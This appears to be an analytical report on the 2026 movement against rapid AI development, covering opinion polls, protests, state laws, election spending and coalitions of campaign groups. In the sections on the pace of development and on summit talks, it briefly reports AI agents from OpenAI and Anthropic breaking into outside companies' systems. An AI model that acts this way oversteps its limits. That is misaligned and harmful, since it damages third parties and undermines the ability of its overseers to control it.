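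There is a good case for counting the staff as part of the pushback anyway. They know what the unreleased models can do, and politicians can't dismiss them as ignorant about AI. Unlike marchers, they could also stop working on the next training run. Many own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, so those who ask for one may be acting against their own interests.

The case against calling this organised pushback is that almost all of these employees have kept building the models. They have not threatened to strike, and most signed a statement, willingly endorsed by their employers, in which they did not ask for a change in the current pace of development.

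Counting individuals by what they ask for or do is more accurate. Jacob Coxon, then still at Anthropic, signed the 28 July list with hundreds of colleagues who supported preparing for a slowdown. He came into open conflict with the industry only in September, when he resigned and issued a public warning.

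## How many people agree, and how many of them act?

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults the following month and found that more of them worried about the speed than before (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

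In 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 Americans, and 59% already backed one of that year's open letters. The difference between 59% and 64% does not show that support rose, because the two polls used different questions.

Even more Americans object to data centres near their homes. In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% against, including 48% strongly against. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports a similar result from the pollster Decision Desk. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned data centres' use of resources such as water and energy, and only a minority mentioned AI itself.

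These are the main American polls, with a dash where the sample size is missing:

| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025 | — | Should superintelligence wait until it is provably safe and controllable? | 64% yes |
| Gallup | October 2025 | — | Should there be rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
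| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026 | — | Building AI data centres in your area | 71% oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | — | Building new data centres in your area | 49% oppose, 21% support |
| Quinnipiac University | By April 2026 | — | Is AI a force for harm or good? | 55% harm |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 | Building new data centres in your area | 61% oppose, 14% support |
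| Decision Desk | 2026 | — | AI data centres near your community | 69% oppose |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | — | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |

### How the wording changes the answer

Gallup found that 71% of respondents opposed local data centres, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, asking at almost the same time, found that 49% did. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed them, which about 30% did, and Gallup specified that the data centres were for AI. If the neutral option explains the whole 22-point difference, about three-quarters of the people who chose it were leaning against. Gallup's figure therefore includes people who only lean against local data centres, and Annenberg's is closer to the share who had decided that they were opposed.

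Annenberg's own figure for opposition to local data centres then rose to 61% in four months. This is better evidence of a trend because one pollster asked the same question each time. But Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) also reports that opinions of AI itself barely moved: 42% expected it to be bad for the country in the spring, and 39% in the summer. People who used AI heavily opposed local data centres almost as often (60%) as people who never used it (64%). A poll about data centres is therefore a poor substitute for one about slowing AI.

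The Future of Life Institute's question was easy to agree with. Few people want to defend building something before it is safe, and the question left out the possible downsides of waiting, such as delayed medicines or China taking the lead. The institute had also written the statement that the poll was testing. Gallup's October 2025 question included slower development, and support was even higher. AP-NORC and Gallup also found that the public is cautious, and neither campaigns for a pause, so the institute did not create this caution. But someone who tells AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast may want more testing or protection for workers, and have no opinion about stopping training runs.

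There is less evidence from other countries. Wiblin writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but his linked source is the AP-NORC poll of Americans. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers. It also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Such a steep fall is surprising because American worry was rising at the time, and it may reflect a change in the question.

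### How much people care

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and the economy. Respondents did not have to choose between these goals, so they could call all of them important.

Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) used a harder test, asking British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. More people would probably name AI after the events of 2026, but Wiblin, who wants public pressure on governments, still wrote in November that the issue "isn't yet extremely important" to the public.

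Americans who consider AI their most important issue may find it hard to choose a party on that basis, because few people think either main party would handle it better than the other.

### A rough count for the United States

The United States has about 270 million adults, so AP-NORC's 64% represents roughly 170 million people, very few of whom have acted on that view.

| What people did | Rough number | Share of the 170 million | Main weakness of the number |
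|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence | 100,000 at most | 1 in 1,700 | It is the worldwide total, so the American number is lower |
| Joined the October 2026 walkout to "freeze" AI | 1,200 | 1 in 140,000 | It assumes that all 50 or so rallies were as small as the one at OpenAI |
| Volunteered for PauseAI US | 300 | 1 in 570,000 | It assumes that all 30 local groups are the size of the one in Boise |

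The last two numbers are little better than guesses. The 170 million is also uncertain, because answering a poll takes almost no effort. But even if the walkout was ten times as large as the table's estimate, only one in 14,000 of the people who agree took part.

Many Americans are willing to protest. *Protest in Trump's America* (Fisher, 2026) analyses a spring 2026 survey of more than 23,000 Americans, in which about 16% said they had taken part in a protest on some issue and another 28% said they wanted to. If protesters are as likely as anyone else to think AI is developing too fast, about 28 million Americans hold that view and have protested, though nearly all of them about something else.

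Some gap between agreeing and acting is normal. In 1983 the sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a Dutch town before and after a demonstration against nuclear missiles, one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history up to then. About three-quarters of the people they interviewed sympathised with the protest, but only about 4% went, or one in 19 of those who sympathised.

Agreement alone does not make the 170 million organised. Pollsters question people separately, and two people can give the same answer without having met or wanting the same thing. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, and to a teacher in Utah who is frustrated that President Trump opposes regulation. In Diani's terms, a poll can't show whether these two have ties or feel they are on the same side. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety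 Movement*, similarly thinks a movement would need both widespread attention to AI safety and an organised constituency that puts pressure on policymakers. The polls are fairly weak evidence of that attention and no evidence of an organised constituency.

### Which messages get people to act

Social Change Lab calls the gap between agreement and action the "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund appeal for money to study it. In March 2026 the lab ran a trial with 3,467 British adults, summarised in the LessWrong post. It randomly assigned them to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the lab's index, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores compare the harms with one another and are not percentages of people who would act. Anger was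 the only emotion that predicted action.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, also found that messages about extinction moved people least. In this test, however, messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that extinction messages have less effect because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential change adds up, and cannot see where they fit into a story about extinction.

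People may not act on the issue that frightens them most. According to Transformer, other research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. But someone who fears autonomous weapons may not know of anything to do about them, whereas a resident who opposes a data centre can go to a council meeting. According to the LessWrong post, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. PauseAI's group in Boise, a much larger place, had 500.

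Safety campaigners could reasonably reply that a trial measures a message's average effect, while a protest group needs only a few committed people. A warning about extinction that bores 99 people in 100 but persuades one to campaign every weekend would do badly in a trial, yet it could still build a group like PauseAI. The group's London march in November 2026 had a narrower message than the one in February and apparently drew a bigger crowd.

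Leading with local harms also has a drawback, since people who join to protect their water supply may not care about training runs. The LessWrong post argues that narrow campaigns can widen, citing the one that followed the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful content on social media. That campaign began with children's safety and contributed to a broad law on online platforms. The author admits that the step from such campaigns to controls on frontier models is the least proven part of the argument. There is better evidence that warning about extinction does not distract people from other harms. The post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which the warnings raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate problems.

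By the end of Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is hundreds of times the share of worried Americans who have signed the statement on superintelligence. Some of the difference must come from the setting, because participants had just read about the dangers and had the petition in front of them. But the difference also suggests that many people have not signed anything because nobody has asked them.

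Getting people to do more than sign is harder. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five messages about protest rights on around 3,500 British adults. Three made people say they were more willing to act, but only one changed what they did. That message gave examples of protests that had worked, and it increased clicks on a real petition or a tool for contacting MPs by just two percentage points. In Britain, 73% of people think protest rarely or never makes a difference. Even those who think it works can leave it to others, since they would benefit from safer AI whether or not they marched.

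### What protest does to public opinion

Social Change Lab's best evidence on this comes from animal rights. In 2023 the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Rogers, Özden and colleagues polled the public about it and found more attention to the issue but no clear gain in sympathy. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive protests can worsen attitudes at first, but that the backlash does not seem to last.

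Social Change Lab's *Expert survey on social movements and protest* found that 69% of academics who study protest thought disruption was effective for causes that the public already knows about and supports, such as action on climate change. Only 30% thought so for well-known causes with little support. Most people already want AI to slow down, which by that reasoning should make Stop AI's blockades less risky than they look, but the experts were judging well-known causes, and few people may know what Stop AI wants.

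*Protest movements*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions some of this research because people surveyed before and after a protest may say what they think the researchers want to hear. A comparison group does not solve the problem if seeing the protest changes how people answer as well as what they believe. The lab's randomised trials of messages are more reliable, though they test the effect of reading a text, not of experiencing a protest.

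### The nuclear freeze

American campaigners who want to "freeze" AI have a precedent in the nuclear freeze movement, in which majority support turned into mass action. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote a short call for both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals. Peace groups and churches took it to local meetings. More than 150 Vermont towns endorsed it in March 1982, and about a million people rallied in New York that June. In November, voters approved the freeze in most of the states that had it on the ballot, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May.

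Polls typically found that about 70% of Americans supported the nuclear freeze, slightly more than the 64% who now think AI is developing too fast. But roughly one American in 230 went to the freeze rally in New York, if everyone there was American, while perhaps one in 280,000 joined the walkout over AI. The freeze campaign could build on a network of churches and peace groups, and it had a single text that towns could vote on, so supporters could act locally. The nearest equivalent for AI is a local vote on a data centre, which decides only whether it can be built there.

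The comparison fails in other ways:

- Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, because the United States had used two. Nobody has seen a superintelligence.
- Freeze supporters had no personal use for warheads, but 59% of Americans told Annenberg that they had used AI at least a few times in the past month. A pause would ask them to wait for better versions of something they use.
- Two governments controlled most of the weapons, and voters could put pressure on one of them directly. Private companies in several countries develop AI.
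- Satellites could count missile silos, whereas inspectors would find it harder to tell what a data centre full of chips is doing.

The freeze campaign also failed to win a freeze. President Ronald Reagan opposed it and kept building nuclear weapons, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states with 59% of the vote. If about 70% of voters still wanted a freeze, then at least 29% of all voters wanted one and still voted for Reagan.

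## Have the campaigns changed laws, elections or the pace of development?

Campaigners have helped to pass laws on AI and to stop Congress from overriding them. They have not persuaded any government to pause the training of frontier models, which is what many of them want most.

### How to judge success

The sociologist William Gamson measured success in two ways in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American groups that challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945. The first is acceptance, which a group wins when its opponents come to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" (quoted in Giugni, 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). The second is new advantages, which a group wins when the people it speaks for get something they wanted, during the campaign or soon afterwards. A group can win both, acceptance alone, new advantages alone,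 or neither, and there are examples of all four outcomes in AI.

| Gamson's outcome | Accepted? | New advantages? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | The Hollywood writers' union, which won limits on AI from the studios |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | Organisers of the March 2023 letter, whom politicians listened to but who got no pause |
| Pre-emption | No | Yes | Families suing the chatbot company Character.AI, which restricted teenagers' use before any court had settled their claims |
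| Collapse | No | No | Guido Reichstadter, whose hunger strike outside Anthropic led to no reported talks |

Gamson was judging campaigns that had ended. Most of the campaigns about AI have not, so today's co-optation could still become a full response.

The causes of success are harder to identify. Gamson attributed much of a group's success to things it controls, such as having a single demand and avoiding factions. Giugni reports that Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that organisation and tactics made no difference, whereas national crises did. Other researchers who reanalysed the data mostly agreed with Gamson. They also found that groups did better if they were not trying to remove their opponent, which suggests that Stop AI has a lower chance of success because it wants the government to close OpenAI.

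Campaigns, accidents and company interests often push AI policy in the same direction. If Congress requires outside testing of new models in 2027, the cause could be lobbying by campaigners, the break-in at Hugging Face, or support from Anthropic, which wants such a law. The best evidence of the campaigners' influence would be proof that they drafted the measure, or a provision that they wanted and the companies did not.

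### What came of 43 disputes over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* is the broadest study of what such challenges achieve. Its researchers searched a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and the news, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped at 43, when further cases no longer showed them anything new. They then sorted the outcomes into four levels:

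- individual, such as compensation or a corrected exam grade;
- system, where the institution repairs or withdraws the AI system;
- structural, such as a new law or a change in how a company runs its service;
- minimal or unresolved, where little or nothing changes.

Companies and authorities usually resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, defending the system, keeping information secret, disputing people's right to challenge them, or making small concessions and delaying the rest. Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ruled against the airline. Google gave up Project Maven after its employees protested, but protests against its later cloud contract with the Israeli government have failed. That contract does not allow Google to withdraw services.

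Challengers won quickly when the harm was immediate, someone was clearly to blame and there was a ready alternative. Britain's government could drop its exam-grading algorithm within days because teachers' assessments were available. The 2023 pause letter had none of these advantages. It warned of future harm and asked companies to give up the work they were competing over, so the researchers put it in the lowest category. Victories can also be rolled back. In 2024 San Francisco's voters weakened the city's ban on facial recognition by letting the police use surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval.

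The study covers well-documented cases rather than a random sample, so it cannot provide a success rate. It also provides little evidence about slowing AI in general, because only the letter and Reichstadter's hunger strike asked for that. The study treats both as finished within a year, so it doesn't count the Future of Life Institute's later campaigning towards the letter's result.

### The fight over state laws

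In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

Campaigners can claim part of this victory. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a five-year compromise but abandoned it after child-safety advocates and others objected. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also opposed the clause, and they had their own reason to protect their states' powers. The Alliance for Secure AI, a new non-profit that warns about advanced AI, launched advertisements aimed at left and right, but only at the end of June, which was probably too late to change many votes.

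Supporters of pre-emption kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them. A draft House bill in June 2026 would have overridden them. The Alliance instead asked for minimum federal rules that states could exceed.

By then the states had their own AI requirements to protect. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) is the source for the requirements below, except for the audits, which come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

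| Law | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |

None of these laws pauses training. A company can train a model of any size if it publishes its framework and reports its incidents. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold.

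Campaigners' influence is easiest to trace in California, where outside groups can formally sponsor bills, helping to write and promote them. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most expensive models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Its sponsors included Encode, a group founded by young activists, and Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. Campaigners got catastrophic AI risk into law, but resistance from the companies and the governor kept the law weak. It mostly requires the leading companies to publish safety frameworks, which they had already promised to do.

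Similarly, the New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this clause and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois then went further than either state by requiring audits.

### The money on each side

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who is one of the RAISE Act's two main authors, became the chief target of the AI industry's election spending when he ran for Congress. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. The news site NOTUS reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

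In June 2026, two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched a much smaller group to oppose Leading the Future, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. The group had about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, and hoped to raise $15 million. But Leading the Future also had a well-funded opponent, Public First, whose non-profit received $40 million from Anthropic, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*.

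| Network | Position | Main donors | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Lost all three competitive races it had picked |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
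| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation | Technology workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposition to candidates friendly to the industry | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Gage, using election filings, puts direct spending for and against candidates at $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the side of regulation. The industry's critics therefore outspent it in these races, contrary to the common picture, although their largest backer was itself an AI company. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of $79 million, from another tracker. Neither total includes all of Leading the Future's spending, because its network includes non-profits.

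### From the primaries to November

Leading the Future began well, backing the winners of three Republican primaries in March. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described all three as almost certain to reach Congress. The North Carolina winner was presumably Laurie Buckhout, who lost in November after the group had spent $509,000 on her primary.

The biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". The spending also made AI a more visible issue, as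 Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted and Bores later said.

In July the industry's network still had $31 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that its biggest spending might be still to come. But the network turned out to be cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), drawing on the same analysis, reports that by late October only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the rest had gone to primaries. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

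On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive race, supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

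White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, warns against judging super PACs by how many winners they backed, because they can give small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The cryptocurrency industry's main network claimed a success rate of about 92%, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races won. The same caution applies to the critics' perfect record:

- Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so their 11 targets were really 10 people.
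- Nine of the 10 were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from them.
- In Husted's race the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million on his side and he still lost, which suggests that money was not what decided it.

The Democratic wave also seems to explain Public First's results. The group offered voters in both parties much the same message about AI, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he then lost the general election in a district redrawn to favour his party, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose loss the wave cannot explain. Guardrails Alliance helped to defeat him.

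Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Chow (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people can name many major factors and still vote for their usual party. Candidates did think the issue was worth spending money on. Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted by Merchant (2026, *A generative election*).

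The election result could affect future AI laws more than AI affected the election. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, as he thought likely the morning after the election, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and then Trump's signature. Such a law would be a real gain for campaigners, but it would be closer to what Anthropic has asked for than to the treaty PauseAI wants.

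### The pace of development

No government has imposed a general pause on training AI models, and companies have kept releasing them. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI did halt some training after its agents broke into other companies, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Both gave safety reasons, and there is no sign that protesters forced either decision.

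Campaigns may have more effect on pace through data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity. The forecast is about construction, so it does not mean that AI will advance 45% more slowly.

In November the Alliance for Secure AI and other non-profits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other companies under California's unfair competition law to freeze new models. An order in their favour would come closer to the pause that the 2023 letter called for than anything legislators have passed. But the non-profits would have to persuade a judge to stop a whole industry over harm that has mostly not happened yet. *Push and Pushback* found the same difficulty in the 2023 letter.

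### Summit talks and international appeals

Governments often discussed AI in late 2026 but did not agree to slow it down. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Axios had reported in September that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. This followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into outside systems, and the channel looks more like a response to those events than to marches. Marchers demanded a US-Chinese agreement on 14 November, too late to have put AI on the agenda.

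Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, so it probably contains little that they had to be pressured to accept.

Campaigners have a better claim to some influence at the United Nations. On 23 November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. His interest goes back to June 2023, when he told reporters that scientists had compared the danger to nuclear war and that the world had to take their warnings seriously. He was plainly referring to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, published two weeks earlier. The statement gave him an argument, but he cannot make any government act on it.

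### What the industry's spending says about its critics

Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores after he wrote a law on frontier models, which suggests that the industry takes such laws seriously. In 2025, during its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. The groups called the subpoenas intimidation, and in either case OpenAI directed a lot of legal effort at small organisations.

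However, an industry can organise without a movement against it. Cryptocurrency companies faced no comparable protest movement, but they spent about $170 million on the midterms, more than twice the total for both sides on AI, because they were worried about what Congress might do. The same worry mostly explains Leading the Future's money, which it would probably have raised even if PauseAI had never held a protest.

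The network's late change of tactics is more telling. It added a new arm, Building the Future, to promote data centres, which began running advertisements only in mid-October, according to Citation Needed. By then residents had spent two years stopping projects in places like Peculiar, and dozens of towns and counties were about to vote on data centres.

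## Do the campaigners work together and see themselves as one side?

Groups that oppose rapid AI development have begun to organise protests together, but few have worked with the same partners more than once. Most name the big technology companies as their opponents. They disagree about which of AI's dangers matter most, and some think people on the same march are making things worse.

### Who has protested with whom

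| Date in 2026 | Protest | Organisers and partners |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London march | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug, Assemble, Mad Youth Organise |
| 11 July | San Francisco march | Stop the AI Race, Stop AI, PauseAI, QuitGPT, AI Action, Evitable |
| 20 October | US walkout | Irreplaceable and 18 partners |
| 14 November | Paris march | Stop the AI Race, PauseAI's French branch |
| 21 November | London march | PauseAI UK |
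| 5 December | London march | Pull The Plug, Extinction Rebellion |

Most of the partners that Irreplaceable listed for its October walkout were founded for other causes. They include the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, the youth group Voters of Tomorrow and the Asian American group 18 Million Rising. Only three are clearly AI campaigns: Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher David Krueger. Stop the AI Race and Evitable were also among the six groups behind the San Francisco march in July.

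How connected these groups look depends on what counts as a tie. If any two groups on the same list are counted as tied, the two events connect 185 of the 253 possible pairs among the 23 groups. The six groups in July make 15 pairs, and the 19 in October, including Irreplaceable, make 171. One pair, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, is on both lists and is counted only once.

| What counts as a tie | Pairs with a tie | Share of the 253 possible pairs |
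|---|---|---|
| At least one shared event | 185 | 73% |
| Both events shared | 1 | 0.4% |

The 73% is much too high. Irreplaceable may have signed up its partners one at a time, so the nurses and the climate activists would count as connected even if they had never spoken. The 0.4% is too low, because two events give groups little chance to meet again. Repeated ties are still better evidence of a network, because groups that choose to work together again already know what to expect from each other, and their organisers can probably arrange the next protest with a phone call.

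Stop the AI Race has the most repeated ties with other groups. Members of QuitGPT joined its first march in March, four months before the two groups appeared together on the July list. Stop the AI Race has also worked with PauseAI branches in San Francisco and Paris. The October list also includes Food & Water Watch, which had led the call for a national moratorium on building data centres. Its support for a "freeze" on AI connects two campaigns that had mostly been separate.

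### Ties that the lists miss

The safety campaigners have closer ties than the lists of march sponsors show. *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) describes contacts going back to June 2025, when Krueger spoke at PauseAI's first conference. That October, PauseAI UK screened a documentary by Michaël Trazzi, who went on to organise Stop the AI Race, in the British Parliament. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy spoke at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament. PauseAI UK leaves treaty drafting to other organisations, such as MIRI.

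Such lists also leave out shared donors and private planning. But they can exaggerate ties, because a logo on a web page may represent months of work or one email giving permission to use it. Groups that share a name may also be separate. PauseAI US is independent of the other branches, so the "PauseAI" in San Francisco and the one in London were probably different organisations.

The Contentious Politics of AI network, which David Bailey and Masoumeh Mansouri of the University of Birmingham co-ordinate with Gary Smith, keeps the broadest record of who is resisting AI. Its updates for October 2025 to March 2026 cover data-centre protests, copyright lawsuits, strikes, boycotts and safety groups. They also cover vandalised advertisements for an AI pendant in New York and employees who quietly avoid using AI at work. The network asks whether protests against American immigration raids count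 too, since the agency that carries out the raids uses AI.

Most of the joint efforts the newsletter records stay within one cause, such as the environmental groups' call for a data-centre moratorium and the creative organisations' joint report. The main exception is the London march in February, which brought together safety and ethics campaigners. Appearing in the same newsletter does not mean that these people are connected.

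### Why London had two marches at the end of the year

PauseAI advertised the February protest as the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups". The partners did not have to agree on a demand. In its invitation, PauseAI presented the call for chief executives to support a pause as its own demand, and PauseAI (2026) described the other groups as "focusing on existing societal harms". Transformer reported that Global Action Plan, which co-ordinated protests against British data centres the same weekend, also supported the march.

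Miller considered the march a great success in bringing together "historically opposed" interests, and said PauseAI and Pull The Plug were represented in equal numbers. About 300 people marched, so that would be roughly 150 from each group. A commenter on his post said the two groups had used separate sign-up pages. If so, each probably collected contact details only for its own supporters.

In the winter the groups marched separately, two weeks apart. Pull The Plug's invitation to the December march gives no reason. The groups had different demands, but their demands also differed when they marched together in February, so this can't be the whole explanation.

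A likelier reason is that each group could now hold the march it wanted. In the spring, Miller was already planning a protest at least twice as large as February's, timed to coincide with a major conference. He also wanted PauseAI UK to focus on human-level and superhuman AI instead of current harms, partly because he thought it would grow faster that way. After the surge in sign-ups that Foot reported in September, PauseAI no longer needed a partner to draw a large crowd. Pull The Plug partnered with Extinction Rebellion instead, which was an easy choice because Frieda Lurken had helped to found both.

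Neither PauseAI nor Pull The Plug co-organised the other's march. But Pull The Plug invited "any and all organisations and individuals" worried about AI to its own, which would include PauseAI's members. Mills noticed placards there reading "Stop AI before it stops us", a slogan that would also have suited the PauseAI march. Two protests can bring two rounds of news coverage, so separate marches need not mean the groups have quarrelled.

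The December march included people from local campaigns. Socialist Worker reported that a speaker from Nijjor Manush described its fight against a data centre, offices and luxury housing at an old brewery in east London. The coach party from north Devon is the strongest evidence that some opponents of data centres feel part of a larger movement, because the trip took most of a Saturday and was unlikely to sway their own council. Of two passengers who objected to the same planned data centre, only Paul made a complaint that would apply to AI companies everywhere, calling it "a nod to the billionaires". Cheryl, a farmer and councillor, was worried about water after a severe drought.

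### The Pro-Human declaration and coalition

The most deliberate attempt to put everyone on one side is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. More than 40 organisations had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* came out, including faith groups, industry groups and research institutes. The declaration has five principles:

- humans stay in charge of AI and are able to shut it down;
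- no company gets a monopoly, and the benefits are shared widely;
- families and children are protected from manipulative or addictive AI products;
- AI gives people more power over their lives instead of replacing them;
- developers answer for the harm their products cause.

The first principle is what safety campaigners care about most, and most of the others could have come from ethics campaigners. Putting them in one list is a real change from the quarrel of 2023. But one signatory could want a worldwide ban on superintelligence while another wants only warning labels on chatbots.

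The Pro-Human AI Coalition goes further, because its members are supposed to keep working together. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it on 15 September. Project Liberty campaigns for people to control their own data. Its founder, the billionaire Frank McCourt, co-founded the coalition with four others, including Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The coalition has a chief executive, a steering committee and five areas of work, including co-ordinating policy and testing which messages move people "from concern to action".

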